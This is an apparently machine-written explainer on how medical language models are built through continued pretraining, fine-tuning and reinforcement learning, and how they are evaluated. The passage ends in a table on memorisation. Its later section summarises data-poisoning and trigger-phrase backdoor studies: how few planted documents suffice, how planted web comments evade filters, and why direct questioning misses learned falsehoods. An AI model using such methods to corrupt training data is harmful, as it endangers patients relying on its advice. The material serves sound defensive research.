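# Medical language models trained by continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: how they are built, how they fail and how to test them

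## How a general language model is turned into a medical one

A medical language model is a general-purpose language model that developers have trained further on medical material so that it can hold a written conversation with a patient or clinician. Most developers start from an openly available general model. In *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) attribute this largely to cost, since further training needs far less computing than training from scratch.

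How much an error matters depends on who reads the model's answer. When a member of the public asks a chatbot about a symptom, usually no clinician sees the answer before the person acts on it. Some clinics might have a model take a patient's history before a visit. If the model leaves out a question, the doctor may not ask it either, because the doctor works from the summary. A doctor who asks a model for advice on a case can more easily catch a mistake, if there is time to look for one. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, warn that false reassurance and omissions have asymmetric consequences for patients, which common test scores often fail to reflect.

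### What the base model has learned

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare drug name may take several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters.

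Training changes the parameters so that the token that really came next in some existing text becomes more probable. The measure of error is the loss:

loss = −ln p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a pharmacology text contains the sentence "ACE inhibitors can cause swelling of the lips" (ACE inhibitors are a common class of blood pressure drug). The model receives the text up to "the". If it assigns "lips" a probability of 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. If training raises the probability to 0.60, the loss drops to 0.51. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero and a probability of 0.001 a loss of 6.9, so the loss is large when the model assigns a very low probability to the word that comes next. Training averages the loss over a very large number of positions. LLaMA's training text contained more than a trillion tokens.

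The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If the text had said that ACE inhibitors never cause swelling, the same procedure would have taught the model that instead. Sha and colleagues attribute both the models' fluency and their factual unreliability to this objective.

The base model is the general-purpose model that such training produces and that developers then turn into a medical one. It has often already had some training in conversation.

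### Three stages of further training

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token prediction loss as the original pretraining, but on medical text such as textbooks, journal articles and clinical notes. The model learns medical vocabulary, facts and style, but little about how to behave in a consultation, because it is still only being trained to continue documents.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the wanted behaviour, each either a question with a good answer or a whole consultation. The loss is again the next-token loss, but developers compute it only on the response, as Wang and colleagues explain. In a consultation, the response is the doctor's side of the conversation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), for example, computes the loss on every turn by the assistant and leaves out the system's instructions and the patient's replies.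 The model therefore learns to produce what a doctor would write at that point in the conversation, including questions if the doctors in the examples asked any.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers rather than copying supplied ones. A scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings and supplies the score. Some developers instead score answers against an exam's answer key or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. This stage does not directly train qualities that the score leaves out.

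Developers do not always use all three training stages. Every model in the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues had gone through supervised fine-tuning, but only a few had gone through all three stages. Reinforcement learning has since become much more common. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) finds fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in a wide range of recent medical models.

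### Zhongjing, an early complete case

Yang, Zhao and colleagues present *Zhongjing* (2023) as the first Chinese medical model built on LLaMA to go through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is far behind current models, but it is a useful example because the team documented each step.

Zhongjing's base model was Ziya-LLaMA, a Chinese-language descendant of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. Ziya-LLaMA's developers had already trained it for general use with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Zhongjing did not start from a model trained only to predict text.

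The team collected about 1.1 gigabytes of medical text for continued pretraining. More than half of it was questions and answers between patients and doctors. Hospital records and reports made up a little under a third, and textbooks made up only 20 megabytes. The team reasoned that textbooks supply basic theory, but a doctor also needs experience of particular patients.

The main fine-tuning dataset contained about 70,000 consultations from 14 medical departments, adapted from real exchanges between doctors and patients. Doctors typing online tend to be terse, so the team used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite their replies in a uniform, professional and friendly style, and to expand some very short exchanges. The team left the patients' questions unchanged. It then filtered the results using a medical knowledge graph, a structured database of medical terms and the relations between them.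 Single questions with single answers outnumbered the longer consultations by about seven to one in the final mix. The team also added medical language tasks, as well as general conversation to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new.

In the last stage, six medical postgraduates or practising physicians ranked the model's four answers to each question. They ranked 20,000 items against nine criteria, prioritising safety, then professionalism, then fluency. One criterion was initiative, which meant asking about the patient's condition when necessary. Where all four answers were wrong, the team replaced them by hand with an admission of not knowing. The team then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the medical model with the proximal policy optimisation algorithm.

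The training described in the preprint *Zhongjing* (2023) needed little hardware, taking a little over nine days on four graphics processors. The appendix lists 103 hours for continued pretraining, 67 for fine-tuning, 5 for the reward model and 46 for reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues tested what the stages contributed by comparing the finished model with versions that had skipped a stage. Against a version without continued pretraining, the full model won 87% of comparisons on professionalism. Against a version without reinforcement learning, it won 81% on safety and gave the longer answer 91% of the time. Medical experts judged safety, but GPT-4 judged the other two dimensions, including professionalism, and a judge can prefer longer answers for reasons that have little to do with medicine. The test consultations also came from the same collection as the training data, which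 favors a model trained on it. With those reservations, the results fit what each stage is meant to do.

Zhongjing did better than the other open Chinese medical models in the comparison and about as well as ChatGPT in several respects. It did worse on safety than ChatGPT, a much larger model with no special medical training.

The appendix also includes a sample consultation with a patient who has had red, peeling, itching skin on the hands and feet for five months, starting after a COVID-19 vaccination. Four rival models answered straight away. Zhongjing asked about current medicines and allergies, as the developers wanted, and the patient then disclosed three allergies and a recent switch to methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system. But in the same turn Zhongjing referred to an earlier cough and chest pain that the patient had never mentioned. This hallucination, a fluent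 statement with no basis, appears in an example the team chose to show the model at its best.

MedAIBase's *AntAngelMed*, a Chinese model from 2025 with 100 billion parameters, was still trained in the same three stages, but with a newer reinforcement learning method called GRPO.

### Knowing the fact and not asking the question

Zhongjing's question about medicines was a good one, because the answer can matter a great deal. For example, a person writes to a medical chatbot, "My upper lip has been swollen since this morning. What can I take for it?" Two weeks earlier, they started an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure, but they don't mention it because it seems unrelated to the swelling.

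The pill is very likely the most important fact in the case. Lip swelling in someone taking an ACE inhibitor is a red flag, a sign of a possible emergency, because the swelling can spread to the tongue and throat and block the airway. The antihistamines that help with an ordinary allergic reaction do little for this swelling. This person needs urgent medical care, and a clinician has to decide before the next dose whether they should keep taking the drug.

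A model may have learned all of this and pick the right answer to an exam question that names the drug. But if the patient's message doesn't mention the drug, the model may suggest an antihistamine and a cold compress, which is reasonable advice for other patients but not for this one. The model has to ask what the patient is taking, because training on more medical text can't supply that fact.

In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much follow-up questions improve diagnosis. They took 1,034 synthetic patient records, hid about half of each patient's symptoms, and had five general models name the diagnosis. Answering directly, the models named the exact diagnosis in at most 11% of cases. Rephrasing the question first did not help, since rephrasing adds no information.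 When a separate program asked follow-up questions and passed on the replies, accuracy rose to between 58% and 71%. The study's design partly explains the size of this gain, because the researchers kept only cases that the visible symptoms could not settle, and always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%. Real patients' replies are also vaguer than those drawn from a database. Still, the models were the same with and without the questions, so the gain came from the added information and the way the program organised it.

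By default, models seldom ask for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) covers 5,000 real queries to a commercial general-purpose assistant. More than half lacked critical information, and the models in the study asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases. Larger models were not clearly better. This may be partly because guessing often works. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models answered clinical questions with 58% to 69% accuracy when they had limited information about the patient, compared with 86% to 91% when they had all of it. A casual tester could therefore easily be satisfied with a model that guesses.

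Prompting a model to ask follow-up questions is not a reliable fix. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites results from MediQ, a test in which models can request more details about a patient, showing that such prompting made their diagnoses worse. To benefit from asking, a model has to ask the right question and then use the answer.

Models can also ask many questions politely and still miss important information. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general and medical models in consultations with simulated patients, which are language models playing patients, here based on hospital records. All twelve scored between 4.4 and 5 out of 5 on interviewing skill, but their rates of failing to cover the patient's past medical history ranged from about 62% to 95%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest interviewing score, 4.99, and a 93% omission rate. The three medically trained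 models all had omission rates in the lower part of the range, but so did several general models, so medical training at best reduced the problem. An AI evaluator did the scoring, with checks by clinicians, and the exact rates depend on its standards, but such a wide gap between interviewing skill and coverage is hard to explain by scoring alone.

### Safety, reliability and validation

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines these three words separately, using definitions from international standards, though people often use them interchangeably. The swollen lip example helps show how they differ.

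NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. For a medical model, this has to include harm that the model allows as well as harm that it causes. For example, a patient who needs medical care may take an antihistamine the model suggested, feel looked after and stay at home, even though the drug itself is not dangerous to suggest.

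Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. A model that asks about new medicines in nine conversations out of ten will probably look fine in a demonstration, but in the tenth it recommends a cold compress without asking. A model that recommends the compress every time is consistent but not reliable, because it never does what the situation requires. A reliable model must also perform as required for different patients, and an average score would hide differences between them. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a test that kept the clinical facts fixed and varied how simulated patients expressed themselves. All the models diagnosed markedly better when the patient came across as more educated, and accuracy fell substantially when the patient spoke in broken language.

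NIST defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. For medical models, the most important part of this definition is "specific intended use", because evidence for one use does not carry over to another. A high mark on exam questions shows that a model can use facts once someone has supplied them. Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data, and even those tasks differ from answering a worried person typing at home.

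Zhongjing's results have the same limit. Experts judged its written answers safer with reinforcement learning than without, but this does not show that patients would be safe using it, and Yang and colleagues called it a research tool and no replacement for a medical consultation. To validate a model for the person with the swollen lip, a tester would need to repeat the consultation many times, with patients who describe the swelling in different ways and mention the new drug only when asked. Clinicians would then need to check whether the advice would have got each patient to care in time.

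## Deciding whether to specialise a model, and continued pretraining on medical text

Before training, a developer should test the general model under the conditions in which it would be used, because it may already perform well enough. Medical training takes text, computing time and staff. For Zhongjing, continued pretraining alone took nearly half of the computing time.

### Reasons to specialise, and reasons not to

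Language is probably the most practical reason to specialise. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) reports that more than 98% of the articles in PubMed Central, a large free archive of biomedical papers, are in English. A German patient with a swollen lip will probably give the brand name on the box rather than say "ACE inhibitor", and a model trained on mainly English papers about the drug may not connect the two names. Local practice also varies, including which drugs a country licenses and where a patient should go for care at night.

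Privacy can determine whether a hospital specialises a model. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* that strict data protection rules make it impractical to use large commercial models over the internet. The hospital then needs a model that runs on its own machines, usually a small one with less medical knowledge. Doll and colleagues trained German models to find out whether extra medical text could close that gap.

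On the other hand, general models have already been trained on a lot of medical text, often including the same PubMed articles that medical developers use again. General models also improve quickly. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama-3-8B, a general model, scored higher on a public medical leaderboard than a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on an older Llama.

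A cheaper option is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Ren and colleagues class it as a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A hospital can run the search on its own machines and replace a guideline in the collection on the day it changes. But *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) notes that a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved passage. The largest comparisons described below tested models without retrieval, so they don't show how a medical model would compare with a general model that has good retrieval.

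### What direct comparisons have found

Jeong and colleagues compared each of ten medical models with the base model it was built from. The medical models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and included Meditron, which was trained on clinical guidelines and PubMed articles. A shorter version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered seven models and reached much the same conclusion. Both versions use "pretraining" loosely, since some of the medical models were trained largely on exam questions and instructions.

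The extended study used 22 question sets, eight of them about clinical notes. For each model and question set, the team tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, then tested the model with the combination that did best on practice questions. The table gives the share of pairings of model and question set in which the medical model did better than its base, about as well, or worse.

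| Test | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| The same, with the model restricted to answer letters | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| The same, with the model restricted to answer letters | 33.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models on the test's own training questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
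| Clinical notes, after the same kind of fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Restricting the models to answer letters cut the medical models' loss rate in comparisons on knowledge questions from 38% to 15%, while their win rate hardly changed. Many of the losses therefore probably occurred because the models failed to answer in the required format, rather than because they lacked medical knowledge. Fine-tuning can often fix this fault.

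The choice of prompt can reverse the result of comparing a medical model with its base model. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel, a medical model built on Llama 2, beat its base model on none of the knowledge tests and lost on 36% of them. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on 55% and lost on none. On one test, the main difference between the two models' best formats was the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". A developer who spends weeks adjusting prompts for a new medical model and then tests the base model with the same prompts could easily report a false gain.

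Small leads also need a statistical test. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. Only the medical model is right on 34, only the base model is right on 26, and on the other 440 they are both right or both wrong. The medical model leads by 8 questions, or 1.6 percentage points. To judge such a lead, Jeong and colleagues randomly drew as many questions as the test contained, allowing repeats, and recalculated the lead. They did this 10,000 times. In this example, about 95% of the recalculated leads would fall between −1.4 and +4.6 points. This range includes zero, so the lead doesn't count as a clear difference.

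With both precautions and no examples in the prompt, medical models beat their base models in 9.0% of the knowledge pairings. The figure was 74.2% when the team chose prompts for the medical model only and counted every lead as a win. Most of the papers that introduced these medical models had taken neither precaution in full.

Developers who do find gains have a reasonable case for continued pretraining. Xie and colleagues made Me-LLaMA by training Llama 2 on a mix of 129 billion tokens and then fine-tuning it on 214,000 examples. *Me-LLaMA* argues that fine-tuning alone cannot make up for knowledge the base model lacks, and that continued pretraining supplies it far more cheaply than training from scratch. The fifth row of the table partly supports this. After fine-tuning, the medical models never did significantly worse on knowledge questions and did better in over half of the pairings,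 so the extra text had given them a better starting point. But the average gain was only 1.6 points, medical models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to gain less often, and there was almost no benefit on clinical notes. Jeong and colleagues did not test Me-LLaMA itself. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* describes Me-LLaMA as better than other open medical models, but that is not a comparison with Llama 2.

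Newer medical models look better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for its base, Gemma 3. The smaller MedGemma models gained a similar amount. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model, scored slightly below its base on these tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). The paper reports AntAngelMed's gain as 0.035 in the text but 0.002 in a table.

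Warner and colleagues used a common prompt for each benchmark and compared raw win rates, so some of these gains may disappear under the stricter method. The gains also come from each model's medical training as a whole. MedGemma's gains are not evidence for continued pretraining if Ren and colleagues are right to list the model only under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. General commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, still ranked highest.

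Specialisation looks less useful on narrower tests. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) covers critical reading of scientific articles, and MedGemma 27B got 28% of the questions entirely right against 27% for Gemma 3. That difference was not significant in a paired test, which found a significant difference for only one other pair of models. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM all did worse than their general counterparts at checking trial reports, even though such models train on biomedical papers. The task mostly requires finding information in the supplied text, which general models already do well.

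*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested whether 16 open models gave the same answer when a case was reworded without changing its meaning. Medical models had no consistent advantage over general ones, which were steadier in some of the pairs compared. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) concludes that there is still no firm evidence that medical models consistently do better in daily clinical work.

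The clearest gains from continued pretraining itself come from the German study. Doll and colleagues tested three models on four sets of German medical exam questions before and after the extra training. Mistral-7B's average rose from 49.7% to 56.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 59.1% to 64.9%. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters rose only from 71.9% to 73.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance given standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score. BioMistral, whose continued pretraining used mainly English papers, scored 43.6%, below every general model in the comparison.

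Size still mattered more than specialisation. The 24-billion-parameter model, with no added medical training, beat both medical 7-billion-parameter models by a wide margin. In head-to-head comparisons of written answers, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, the best medical 7-billion model won 31% of the time against the larger model, up from 9% before its medical training. A hospital that can run the larger model should therefore start with it. The case for continued pretraining is strongest when the hardware allows only a small model and the base model is weak in the patients' language. For a large, recent model working in English, the expected gain is small, and the training could make the model worse.

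### Choosing and cleaning the text

Each kind of medical text teaches a model something different. Research papers are plentiful and easy to get, but they describe studies more than the care of one person. Guidelines give direct instructions, but there are few of them and they go out of date. Hospital records show how clinicians write in practice, but privacy law restricts access to most of them, and a model can memorise details from the records it trains on. Questions that patients post online contain everyday wording that papers lack.

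Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DxDirector*, built DxDirector-7B from Llama-2-7B to conduct a diagnosis step by step from a vague first complaint. For continued pretraining they used publicly available text: 16.1 million paper abstracts, 5 million full papers and 35,000 guideline articles. They credit Meditron's developers for the collection. Guidelines are the closest of these to advice, but they make up fewer than two in every thousand documents. EHR-R1, one of the models that Ren and colleagues survey, instead used 3.5 million long-term patient records.

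Where no suitable collection exists, a developer can filter one out of the web. Doll and colleagues began with 428 million German web pages. They had a general language model label about 260,000 of them as medical or not, and three people checked 100 of the labels. They then used the labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole collection. It kept 7.3 million pages, or 5.1 billion words. On held-out pages, 95% of those it marked as medical were labelled medical, and it found 80% of the pages with that label. This kind of filter selects pages by subject and does not check whether they are accurate. The team acknowledges that misinformation in the web collection carries over, and deliberately planted falsehoods would too.

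The Chinese company Baichuan added quality filters, described in *Baichuan-M1* (2025). Small models scored each medical document for quality and value, and medical experts picked out more than 200 authoritative sources. The company removed duplicates, cut back overrepresented material such as health advertising, and repeated the best documents up to ten times. In its experiments on general text, repeating good documents worked better than only throwing out bad ones. Rare diseases appear in few documents, so some developers organise their text around diseases, drugs and other medical entities to fill gaps in coverage.

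Baichuan also had language models write more than 100 billion tokens of new medical text. For textbooks and guidelines, a model picked out a fact, wrote an exam question about it, answered without the source, then corrected its answer against the source. Doctors record what they decided but often not why, so for patient records a model extracted each decision and the evidence for it, then wrote out the reasoning an expert might have followed. This gives the medical model many examples of reasoning, but the doctor may have reasoned differently, and a plausible explanation can hide the real reason for a decision.

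### Mixing in general text, and how fast to train

Training on medical text alone can cause catastrophic forgetting. The parameters that store medical knowledge are also used for arithmetic, everyday language and instruction following. If every training example is medical, the loss does not penalise a change that improves the prediction of drug names but damages an unrelated ability.

Replay is the usual protection. The developer mixes general text, similar to what the base model first learned from, into the medical text. If r is the share of general text, training reduces the combined loss:

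loss = (1 − r) × loss on medical text + r × loss on general text

When r is zero, training does not penalise forgetting. A higher r protects more of the old abilities but leaves less of the training for medicine. Xu and colleagues added 500,000 items from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites to their 21 million medical documents, so r was a little over 2% by document count. The share of tokens may be quite different, because an abstract is much shorter than a full paper. No single value of r is right for every model, so a developer has to find one by training small models on several mixtures and testing both medical and general skills.

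The mixture can also change during training. *CareBot* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) split continued pretraining of a Chinese and English model into a "Stable" and a "Boost" stage, to bridge the gap between general and medical text and smooth the transition to fine-tuning. A separate model, DataRater, scored the quality of the text.

Baichuan-M1 takes the same idea much further. The company trained it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, about 155 times as many as Me-LLaMA's continued pretraining used. The first 12 trillion were relatively easy text, with no large increase in the medical share. The company raised the share of medical and difficult text over the next 6 trillion and kept the most complex and practical material for the last 2 trillion. On the company's own set of medical tests, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 72.2%, compared with 65.4% for a general Qwen2.5 model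 of the same size and 75.0% for GPT-4o. Few hospitals or universities could afford to train a model at this scale. Training from scratch also leaves no base model for comparison, so the result can't show how much of the lead over Qwen2.5 came from the medical text.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

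Each training step moves the model's weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate scales the size of that step. With a high rate, the model learns new material quickly but also overwrites old material quickly. Baichuan-M1's rate peaked at 0.0004 and ended at 0.00002, a twentieth of the peak, and many base models finish training with similarly small steps. Jumping straight back to a high rate can undo the adjustments made in those last steps. Doll and colleagues dealt with unstable training by raising the rate gradually over the first 500 steps, then lowering it linearly.

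The German team protected the old abilities by merging. After continued pretraining, they combined the medical model's parameters with those of the original, using a formula called spherical linear interpolation:

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × original + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × medical

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of parameters, treated as vectors, and t runs from 0 (all original) to 1 (all medical). The team used different values of t in different parts of the network. Merging takes little compute because it needs no further training. It restored some of the lost ability to follow instructions and slightly raised average exam scores.

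### How the damage shows

A model's exam scores can rise while it becomes worse to use. After medical training and merging, the German Mistral-7B averaged 56.5% on the exams, nearly seven points above the original, but it mixed languages in 207 of 216 written answers, compared with 12 before. The Qwen model, trained on the same text, did not develop this fault. Both models became wordier, but they also made fewer false statements and sounded overconfident less often, as assessed by GPT-4.1. The merged 24-billion model had the best exam average and few visible faults, yet it lost to its base model when GPT-4.1-mini compared their answers.

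General reasoning can suffer too. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested how well models handle numbers in clinical text. General models as a group did better than medical ones on every task, with the largest gaps in comparing and combining values. Meditron3, a later version of Meditron, lost much more compared with its base model when built on Llama 3.1 than on Qwen2.5. UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, both fine-tuned on worked-out reasoning, did better than their base models at comparing and combining values. The medical models' one advantage was that their accuracy usually fell less when the numbers appeared in realistic notes rather than in a fixed template.

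More medical text does not always make a small model knowledgeable. DxDirector-7B was trained on 21 million medical documents but did worse on basic science than DeepSeek's models, which are nearly a hundred times larger. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its size. They report that it diagnosed more accurately than much larger general models when each had to work from a vague complaint, but they had trained it for that procedure, whereas the other models were only prompted to follow it.

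Outdated advice is harder to spot because it reads as fluently as current advice. Suppose nine documents in the training text recommend an old dose and one recommends the new dose, in otherwise identical wording. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the old dose a probability of 0.9, even if that dose is now considered dangerous. All eight models in *Facts Fade Fast* had memorised outdated medical information, and the study traced some of it to training data. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models may treat old and new recommendations as equally valid.

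A developer can remove guidelines that newer ones have replaced, and put the date and issuing body at the top of the rest. Dates alone may not be enough, because models have trouble tying a recommendation to its year. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models what a guideline from a particular year recommended, and accuracy on older versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones. For doses and other advice that changes often, retrieval from a maintained collection is safer, provided that the developer checks that the model follows what it retrieves.

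### Checks before going on

The developer should use the paired test described above to compare the specialised model with its exact base model, and decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the cost. The base model should have the prompts that work best for it and, if the product will use retrieval, the same documents to search. Training a control model on the same amount of unfiltered text also helps. Doll and colleagues made this kind of comparison to separate the effect of medical text from that of more training in German.

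Continued pretraining does not teach conversation, so a developer who tests a model straight afterwards could reject a useful one. It is fairer to give the original and the further-pretrained model the same short round of fine-tuning and compare them again, since Jeong and colleagues found the gains at that stage. Scoring answers both with and without restricting the model to answer letters helps to distinguish missing knowledge from poor formatting.

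Besides exam questions, the developer should test whether the model still does arithmetic, follows formatting instructions, stays in the patient's language and refuses dangerous requests. The tests should also include reworded versions of the same case and questions whose right answer has changed in recent years. For the person with the swollen lip, the new model should ask about medicines at least as often as the old one did over many conversations. If medical scores rise but these other abilities decline, the developer can add more replay, lower the learning rate or try merging. If medical scores do not rise, it is better to keep the base model and move on to fine-tuning.

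Many developers of recent models skip continued pretraining. The survey by Ren and colleagues lists Baichuan-M2, MedFound, Citrus and EHR-R1 as using it, but lists MedGemma, Lingshu, HuatuoGPT-o1 and UltraMedical only under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and AlphaMed only under reinforcement learning. AlphaMed's developers rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and medical reasoning emerged without training on worked examples. Developers probably skip continued pretraining because it is expensive and base models already contain a lot of medical knowledge. If the starting model is already good at conversation, continued pretraining can also damage that ability, which later stages then have to restore.

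## False and private material in the training data

A developer who skips continued pretraining has less text to check, but fine-tuning data can still contain false medical statements and details about real patients. A model can learn either without scoring lower on medical exam questions, so a developer who tests only accuracy on those questions may not notice.

### Medical misinformation

Some false statements get into training text by accident, because web pages contain mistakes and old guidelines stay online. People can also plant them on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning.

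Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a data-poisoning attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They inserted false medical text, written by AI, into the Pile, a large training dataset used by many developers. According to NYU Langone, the team's health system, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US patient safety agency, concludes that the resulting models could compromise patient safety. A significant rise may still be small, though, and a simulation can't show how often such attacks happen.

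The most popular open benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. False text about one drug can have little effect on an exam score. If only two of the exam's 1,000 questions mention that drug, the model can lose at most 0.2 percentage points.

The team therefore proposed a program that compares the medical relationships in a model's answer, such as which drug treats which disease, with those in a knowledge graph. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in near-real time. That figure doesn't show how many correct answers the program would also flag. The program also can't catch omissions. If a model told the person with the swollen lip to try an antihistamine, the answer would pass the check because antihistamines do treat allergic swelling.

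### How much false text it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of one kind of attack. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the share in the study by Alber and colleagues. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

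These results may not carry over to false medical facts. Nothing in the clean text contradicts a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, but the clean text contains thousands of correct statements about a common drug. Teaching a model a false claim about that drug probably takes more poisoned examples, and the number probably depends on how well the rest of the text covers the drug.

For general damage, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

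relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × (share of corrupted text)^a

C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that a generally equals 2 under smooth conditions, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest this is because rare but informative examples can bring a below 2, which makes the damage shrink more slowly as the text gets cleaner.

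Continued pretraining can change a model's answers about a specific fact while leaving its general performance intact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models on plausible false claims. At poisoning rates of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of responses flipped from true to false. No large web collection has that much false material overall, but only a few documents may cover a rare disease, and one poor source could supply half of them.

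### Why filters and direct questions miss it

Ordinary cleaning removes much of the planted text but not all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated what happens to text that outsiders add to web pages through public comments. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the added comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates leave planted text in about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because the pages around the comments differed. When a language model rewrote the text, about two thirds of the planted claims survived.

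Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Pfizer over Moderna. Fine-tuning on clean conversations left about 40% of the resulting bias in the smallest model and under 15% in the larger ones. Fine-tuning therefore helps, but a developer can't rely on it to remove false claims a model has learned.

Asking the model about the fact is not a sufficient test either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities and matched copies on true ones. When tested directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. But when a fixed program used their answers to yes-or-no questions to pick one of eight cities, it picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the copies trained on true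 statements.

A model could also pass the direct test on a fact and still make decisions based on the false version. With half as many false statements, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 decisions, 26 of which concerned facts on which it still passed the direct test. A medical model might likewise confirm that ACE inhibitors can cause lip swelling and still give advice that doesn't account for it.

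In a separate run, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on a false fact about the spleen. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell by 8.0 points. Training on the true fact lowered the score by nearly as much, with a difference of only 0.2 points, so a developer who compared the model only with its base could not have attributed the drop to the false fact.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

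Text from patient records may be accurate and still cause harm if the model repeats it. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the opening of a training document (the prefix) and comparing its continuation with the original. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) mainly looked for 30 consecutive matching tokens. They ran the same test on general models for comparison, because a model can reproduce a stock phrase without having trained on that document. The table gives results with 50-token prefixes.

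| Training | Text tested | What the model reproduced | Medical or fine-tuned model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, Meditron-7B | Clinical guidelines | 30 tokens in a row | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Continued pretraining, Me-LLaMA-13B | Hospital notes | 30 tokens in a row | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning, Med-Llama-3-8B | Exam questions | 30 tokens in a row | 4.2% | 3.1% |
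| Fine-tuning, Med-Llama-3-8B | Exam questions | An answer option removed from the prompt | 15.0% | 6.5% |
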